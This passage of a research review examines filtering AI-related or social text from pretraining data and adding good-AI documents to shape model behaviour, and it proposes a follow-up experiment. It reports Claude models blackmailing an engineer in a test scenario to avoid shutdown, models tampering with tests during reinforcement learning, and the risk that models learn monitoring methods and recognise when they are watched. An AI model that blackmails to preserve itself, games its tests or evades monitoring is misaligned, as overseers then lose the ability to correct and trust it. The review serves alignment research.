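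The only hint comes from personality tests. The researchers told the base models that they were AI systems, then gave them about 8,000 questions measuring traits such as agreeableness and psychopathy. Each question has two answers that indicate a high level of the trait and two that indicate a low level, so guessing gives a score of 50 percent. The filtered model generally scored closer to 50 percent than the baseline, which made it look worse on the negative traits. The researchers think it had little idea how an AI system should behave. But that should also have moved its misalignment rate towards 50 percent, and the rate moved further away. Perhaps the model was unsure what kind of character an AI has but could still recognise a dishonest plan, though the tests can't establish this.

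A fair amount of knowledge about AI probably survived the filtering. The researchers adjusted the blocklist until it caught all 230 documents about misaligned AI or similar conflicts in a set they had labelled themselves. They found many of those documents by searching for science-fiction terms or by taking articles from collections of AI safety writing, so the perfect score is weak evidence of recall on ordinary web pages. If half of the 46.5 billion tokens removed from pretraining were really about AI, and the filter caught 99 percent of all such text, about 235 million tokens about AI would remain. The filter also let through any page that mentioned robots or AI in passing without using one of the other listed terms.

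Post-training then taught all the models more about AI. Its examples included 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Even the filtered model was therefore trained on many replies written by an AI assistant, so any test of what filtering alone removed should use the base models.

Geodesic has released the models, so other researchers could run such tests without training any models. They could ask the models about the history of AI and how neural networks learn, in both multiple-choice and cloze form. They could also compare the models' loss on recent articles about AI that were in neither model's training data, or have each model complete a sentence such as "I am an AI, which means that". Testing a model trained only on text from before computers existed would show how well a model can do on these tests with no knowledge of AI.

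### Attempts to change behaviour by adding text

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the added documents on a stronger model. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Geodesic's good-AI documents and another on the same number of bad-AI documents, about 340 million tokens each. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason through math and programming problems, with no safety training that might have hidden the effect.

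On Geodesic's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but they all chose the aligned action more often than Geodesic's models had, and the differences between them were smaller. Other tests did not show the same order. The models trained on good-AI and bad-AI documents scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. The good-AI model did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone, and the bad-AI model did better on a set of difficult questions about human well-being. Agent tests, in which the models carried out tasks instead of just answering, included programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the added documents did.

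Surprisingly, the bad-AI model did at least as well as the untouched model on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the concept of misbehaviour more prominent in the model, which then learns more easily to avoid it. The extra training stage could also have had an effect regardless of what the documents were about. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens about something else would have tested that. The post also raises the possibility that such documents make models better at recognising tests without improving their behaviour.

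OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Geodesic got its largest effects on base models from only about 500 million, so a shortage of text is probably not the whole explanation. The results are good evidence that a model's answers to Geodesic's questions can change a lot without a large change in its behavior. They are not evidence about filtering, because OpenAI only added text, and all three models had already been trained on what the internet says about AI.

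Anthropic has had more success with added text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, so models acting on their own fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles the effect of telling Geodesic's baseline model that it was an AI assistant.

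The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. This significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests. A larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

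Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments do not establish this, because good examples could improve a model's behaviour even if the bad ones had done no harm. To show that the bad text was the cause, Anthropic would have had to train a model without it.

It is also unclear why stories worked for Anthropic but not for Geodesic, which added classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The novels did much less for its models than the documents matched to the test questions. Geodesic suggests this may be because most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, or because a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot generalize from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions.

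### Whether the effects last

Studies also differ on whether the effects last through further training. Geodesic trained its finished models on another 728 million tokens of exam questions and Python programming, and their misalignment rates barely changed. In an earlier draft, Geodesic had reported that about 120 million tokens of similar training largely undid the benefits of post-training for some of the models. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of that compassion, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

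Neither filtering nor good-AI documents protected Geodesic's models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave much more broadly. After training on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all four main models gave extreme answers to unrelated questions. O'Brien, who worked on the study, says that follow-up experiments have had modestly positive results. Young describes one of the group's projects, which used a model with 120 billion parameters and added documents stating that AIs misbehave only in a special mode that a marker in the text switches on. This idea is close to conditional training.

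Geodesic Research now says that alignment pretraining will not work in every case, and that models in replications have already got worse during later training. It considers long reinforcement learning a likely cause of misalignment in the most advanced models. The group has also moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining, which lets it use larger models that others have already pretrained. This is a reasonable way to test adding text about AI, but not removing it, because those models have already been trained on such text. None of these follow-ups trained a model on filtered text, so the evidence that removing natural text about AI improves behaviour still appears to come from a single pair of models.

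### The case for and against removal

*Alignment Pretraining* does not recommend removing all text about AI, even though its filtered model behaved better than the baseline. When good-AI documents were added throughout training, also filtering the data lowered the base model's rate on the article questions from 9.2 to 4.2 percent. After post-training, filtering lowered the rate only from 9.3 to 7.3 percent when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and raised it from 13.2 to 15.6 percent when the prompt contained only the instructions for answering. The paper concludes that the gain is too small to justify the work of filtering and the loss of useful text.

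They also expect a model trained without this text to reason much worse about AI. Developers want models to help with AI safety research, and officials and the public may ask them about the risks. A model trained without any text about deceptive AI would give poor advice on detecting it.

Removing text about AI systems could also make later training more dangerous. During reinforcement learning, a model might discover that it can get a high score by tampering with the tests its programs are supposed to pass. If it has read about this kind of cheating, it may recognise the behaviour as a known fault that its developers want to fix. A model trained on filtered text might discover the trick less often, but could draw worse conclusions from being rewarded for it. This argument is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same reinforcement learning,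 with tests they can tamper with.

The best case for removal is for a much narrower set of texts, those that describe in detail how developers monitor models. Many developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that detailed accounts of the methods could help a model work out when someone is watching. Adding documents about well-behaved AI would not remove that knowledge, and might add to it. Filtering would also let safety researchers publish without worrying that the next generation of models will learn from their papers.

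Nobody has yet shown that filtering out text about tests and monitoring makes a model worse at recognising a test. Geodesic's experiment did not measure this, and its models were probably too weak for the question to matter much. A capable model might also infer from the situation that it is being monitored, or look up testing and monitoring methods if it has a search engine. Researchers could remove only the accounts of tests and monitoring from one model's training text, then compare how well it and an unfiltered model distinguish tests from real use. If the filtered model did worse, developers could use it where undetected testing matters most and keep the unfiltered model for safety research.

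## What the comparisons show about knowledge of people

A list of terms can find most writing about AI, which is a small part of the web, but most of the rest is writing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a system that knows little about people. To test whether filtering can produce one, researchers could remove fiction, forums, dialogue and psychology from one model's training text, then compare its social reasoning with that of a matched model trained on unfiltered text. None of the experiments on biology, medicine, toxicity or AI did this, and no well-known study seems to have done it either, so the evidence has to come from experiments with other purposes.

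### Training with less conversation and fiction

Magnusson and colleagues came closest to testing how removing conversation from training text affects a model's knowledge of people. Their 25 training texts included Dolma 1.7, a large open collection, and the same collection without posts from the discussion site Reddit. They trained three models with a billion parameters on each version, and their tests included SocialIQA, which measures social reasoning. However, Dolma's ordinary web pages also contain stories, advice columns and arguments in comment sections, so the version without Reddit could still contain a great deal about people.

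Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, made larger changes. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained one-billion-parameter models on different selections of 29 billion tokens. They made some selections by changing the proportions of topics or formats, and others by using existing quality filters. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, selects for educational pages. Another, from the DCLM project, selects for text that resembles conversations with GPT-4, and it kept far more comment sections, creative writing and entertainment pages.

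| Training text | SocialIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 49.9% | 57.5% | 62.2% |
| Topics reweighted | 47.8% | 56.2% | 70.3% |
| Formats reweighted | 47.4% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 47.9% | 56.0% | 71.9% |
| DCLM filter | 50.7% | 59.0% | 71.4% |

SocialIQA has three options, so guessing scores about 33 percent. The FineWeb-Edu filter discarded about 85 percent of the text, and its model retained 88 percent of the random-sample model's margin above chance. That figure may understate the loss of social knowledge, because the educational text was better for learning in general (the science score rose by almost ten points). The DCLM filter is a fairer comparison because it raised the science score about as much. Its model scored 2.8 points higher on SocialIQA than the FineWeb-Edu model, as one would expect if comments and stories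 teach social reasoning, but a gap that small could also come from the choice of questions or the random seed.

Neither filter removed writing about people, since educational pages about history, politics and health are full of it. The safety experiments provide even less evidence about knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues' strong biology filter changed the HellaSwag score by only 0.15 points, but virology papers are an unlikely place for a model to learn about everyday scenes.

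In an older experiment, from 2023, the developers of the Pythia models finished training partly trained models on text in which they had replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on tests of stereotypes. This suggests that changing the wording late in training can change what a model associates with men and women. The experiment does not show the effect of removing text about people, because the altered sentences still described who had hired, comforted or deceived whom.

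### Why people are harder to remove than viruses

A filter for social text would probably pass some text that contains small lessons about gratitude, frustration or fairness. Examples include a chemistry paper in which a researcher thanks a colleague and politely disputes a rival's result, a code comment in which a programmer warns the next one not to touch a line that took a week to get right, and an arithmetic exercise in which Anna shares her sweets equally with Ben.

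Social knowledge is also extremely common, and filters remove common facts poorly. Suppose that a quarter of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining text illustrate that people resent being cheated. A filter that removed 99.9 percent of those documents would leave about 100,000, far more than the roughly 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to memorise a fact. A passing illustration surely teaches less than a plain statement, but even if it taught a hundred times less, the remaining documents would be enough.

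Everyday social knowledge is also more like grammar than virology. It consists largely of regularities that appear in many unrelated sentences, so models could probably learn it from indirect evidence, as Patil and colleagues' models learned grammar.

Some knowledge of people should be easier to remove because it appears in relatively few documents, most of which a good classifier could find. Examples are the terms of academic psychology, the customs of a small community and the life of a minor politician. The filtered model might then be unable to define cognitive dissonance but still be able to predict that a man who has bought a bad car will make excuses for it, which is the ability that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

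There is some evidence that social reasoning is separable inside trained models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) identified the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Disrupting the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percent on average, compared with 2.0 percent on tasks of other kinds. This might be encouraging for efforts to confine social knowledge to removable parameters, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. But the effect within a domain was smaller for social tasks than for physical reasoning (16.0 percent), language (20.4 percent), or mathematics, logic and code (32.0 percent), possibly because models store social knowledge more diffusely.

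*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a contrary result. In 13 models, the researchers disabled the units most involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. For most ways of choosing the units, this did the most harm to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things such as which object is in which box. If models use the same mechanisms to follow beliefs and objects, they could acquire part of theory of mind from recipes and stock lists. Neither study varied the training text, so this remains a guess.

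### Models trained only on old text

Text is easier to filter by date than by topic because most publications are dated. Researchers have used publication dates to train models on text from before computers existed, which removes nearly everything about AI and modern life but keeps writing about people. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's libraries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained the 13-billion-parameter model Talkie-1930 on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases.

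Luo and colleagues tested both models for leaks of text from after the cutoff. They first measured how well each model predicted short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. TypewriterLM's average loss rose from 1.24 bits per byte of text for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for those after it, as expected if later events are harder to predict. They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events and had Google's Gemini judge whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. One version of TypewriterLM gave such answers for 20.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.6 percent of those after it. The conversational version of Talkie did so for 53.3 and 0.9 percent. The rates for later events were therefore about 3 and 2 percent of the rates for earlier ones, and some of the later answers may have been lucky guesses.

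Some of the leaks were real. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to long-running publications that the library had catalogued under their first year of publication. For example, a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* from the 1960s or later was dated 1789. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to look for anachronistic phrases, but Talkie still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern social values could also leak in, and Luo and colleagues note that their tests would not detect them.

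*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes how much work it takes to filter text by date, using Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Some seemingly modern words could not be used to identify later text ("stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914). Catalogue dates failed to flag 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions. A check after training found 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from the literary library in the collection made up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the training data. A filter for social text would have no dates to start from and would probably let through far more of the text it was meant to remove.

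Later training can also reintroduce what the date filter removed. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach Talkie to converse, but they also used Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of Talkie answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. The base versions are therefore the ones to test, as with Geodesic's models.

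### Comparisons with modern models

Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture but was trained on 260 billion tokens of modern web text. The two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but about half the gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

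Even these two models are not a matched pair in the usual sense, because they share hardly any text. In the formula for a removal, S is the whole collection and R is a different one. Old books and newspapers differ from web pages in subject and style, and the old text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Adding similar scanning errors to the twin's web text would remove one of the differences between the two models.

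TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, has no matched model trained on unfiltered text, so Luo and colleagues compared it with modern models that also differ in size and amount of training. It scored 36 percent on HellaSwag, against 49 for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters. The researchers then kept only scenes that did not depend on modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of them in nineteenth-century prose, for example by changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM rose to 40 percent and GPT-2 XL fell to 41, which suggests that most of the original gap came from the wording of the test rather than from weaker knowledge of everyday life.

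In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to predict the moral judgements of either Talkie, a historical language model, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those assigned to Talkie became less inclined to believe that people were more moral in the past. The random assignment shows that the choice of model mattered, but not whether the reason was Talkie's earlier training cutoff, its smaller size or its way of talking. The researchers acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

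*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of what the Talkie twins know about people. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some call for a passage that suits a particular social setting, such as what an Indian nationalist historian would have written about British schooling in 1922. When the researchers took each model's choice to be the answer it gave the highest probability, Talkie got 24.9 percent of these questions right and its twin got 13.6 percent. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie scored 44.0 percent and its twin 34.1 percent.

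This looks like evidence that the modern twin has less knowledge of people of the past, but Underwood and colleagues warn that the probability a model assigns to a long answer depends largely on writing style. When models wrote their own answers, the conversational Talkie scored 32.9 on this kind of question and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. A strong modern model can evidently represent people of the 1800s better than a weaker model trained on nothing newer than 1930.

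The historical models are more useful for studying ignorance of AI. Researchers could give Geodesic's questions about AI behaviour to both Talkie base models to find out how often a model trained on almost no text about AI picks the aligned action. Talkie's training text may still include some stories about rebellious machines, since *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot" and has robots exterminate humanity, appeared in English in 1923. Talkie can also pick up a little about computers from its prompt. Given several examples of Python code, it solved a few programming problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example.

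### Whose text the filters remove

Existing safety filters change what a model can learn about people, but unevenly. Stranisci and colleagues found large differences by region as well as by gender. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 99.3 percent of those mentioning Central Americans. A general toxicity classifier flagged 8.1 percent of the same sentences, and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4 percent. The 99.3 percent rate suggests that many of these sentences came from similar sexual pages, so it doesn't show how often the list would remove ordinary writing about the region.

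Filters also differ in which group they flag more often. Unlike the list of sexual terms, a list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people (3.5 against 5.7 percent), because it doesn't contain the slurs aimed at transgender people. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that one of the audit's guardrails, a model that screens a chatbot's conversations, flagged as toxic or demeaning.

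Earlier audits found a similar problem. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used web collection, and found that its word list removed harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. The list also removed text in African American English at a higher rate than text in standard English. According to Stranisci and colleagues, later studies found that classifiers misclassified slurs that queer writers use for themselves, and performed worst on text by the communities they were supposed to protect.

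A model trained on such filtered text would still know a lot about people in general, but it might know some groups mainly through what others write about them. That ignorance would be different from the kind Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, and much less useful. Researchers would need a matched pair of models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, to find out whether the filtered model also reasons worse about those groups.

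### An experiment that could settle it

Wettig and colleagues have released their 200 billion tokens of web text with the topic and format labels, so most of the sorting is done. Researchers could train one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens from each of these versions:

| Version | What to remove |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Mild | Fiction, comments, forums, entertainment, psychology and personal advice |
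| Strong | The same, plus any document with dialogue or words for thoughts and feelings |
| Technical only | Everything except science, mathematics and software, and also code comments and examples with people in them |
| Control | As much non-social text as the mild version loses of social text |

The baseline would already be a random sample of the collection, so the experiment wouldn't need a separate control for random removal. If the technical version had fewer than 29 billion tokens, all the models should train on that smaller amount. Before training, people should read a few hundred passages from each version, sorted by genre, and count how many still reveal something about what a person wants, feels or believes. That count would measure a model's exposure to such information better than the filter's name, since the "technical only" text would still contain plenty of authors defending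 their work.

Based on O'Brien and colleagues' larger runs, each model would take roughly 100 chip-hours, so training three seeds of each of the five versions would cost about $4,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The random-sample model in Wettig and colleagues' experiment scored almost 17 points above chance on SocialIQA, and three seeds should be enough to detect the loss of a quarter of that margin. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to two points between runs at this size, so the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

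SocialIQA alone would not be enough to measure knowledge of people, because a model might fail it for lack of vocabulary. In the false-belief test, the classic test of theory of mind, Mia puts a key in a drawer and leaves, Tom moves it to a box, and the question is where Mia will look first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models often struggle with the question format, but that researchers can instead compare the probabilities of different endings, here "drawer" and "box". A matching question that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs would be where the key is in a photograph taken before Tom moved it. A model that fails only the question about Mia has trouble reasoning about people, while one that fails both may just be bad at following a story.

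Further questions should address the safety concern more directly. The model could read two versions of a progress report, one frank about a fault and one that hides it behind good news, and predict which a hurried manager would praise. All the models should also take science tests and predict unseen technical text, to check that the filtered ones have learned the subjects left in their training text.

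A billion parameters may be too few for the harder questions. GPT-2 did no better than chance on Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks. The researchers should test the baseline first and move to a larger model if it fails. They could also try the questions on Magnusson and colleagues' released models trained with and without Reddit, which would take almost no extra work.

The evidence that knowledge of people survives filtering would be strong if the technical-only model kept at least three quarters of the baseline's margin on the social questions. It would be strong evidence against survival if social scores fell steadily with the dose and ended near chance, while scores on the photograph questions and the science tests held up. If all the scores fell together, the technical text was probably too narrow to teach ordinary English, and the result would be weak evidence about knowledge of people.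 The researchers should set these thresholds before they train the models.

Researchers should then repeat the baseline and the technical-only version at around seven billion parameters. If the larger filtered model kept a bigger share of its baseline's social ability than the smaller one did, it would presumably be inferring more from the traces that people leave in technical writing. Filtering would then work worst on the most capable models, where an overseer has the most reason to use it.
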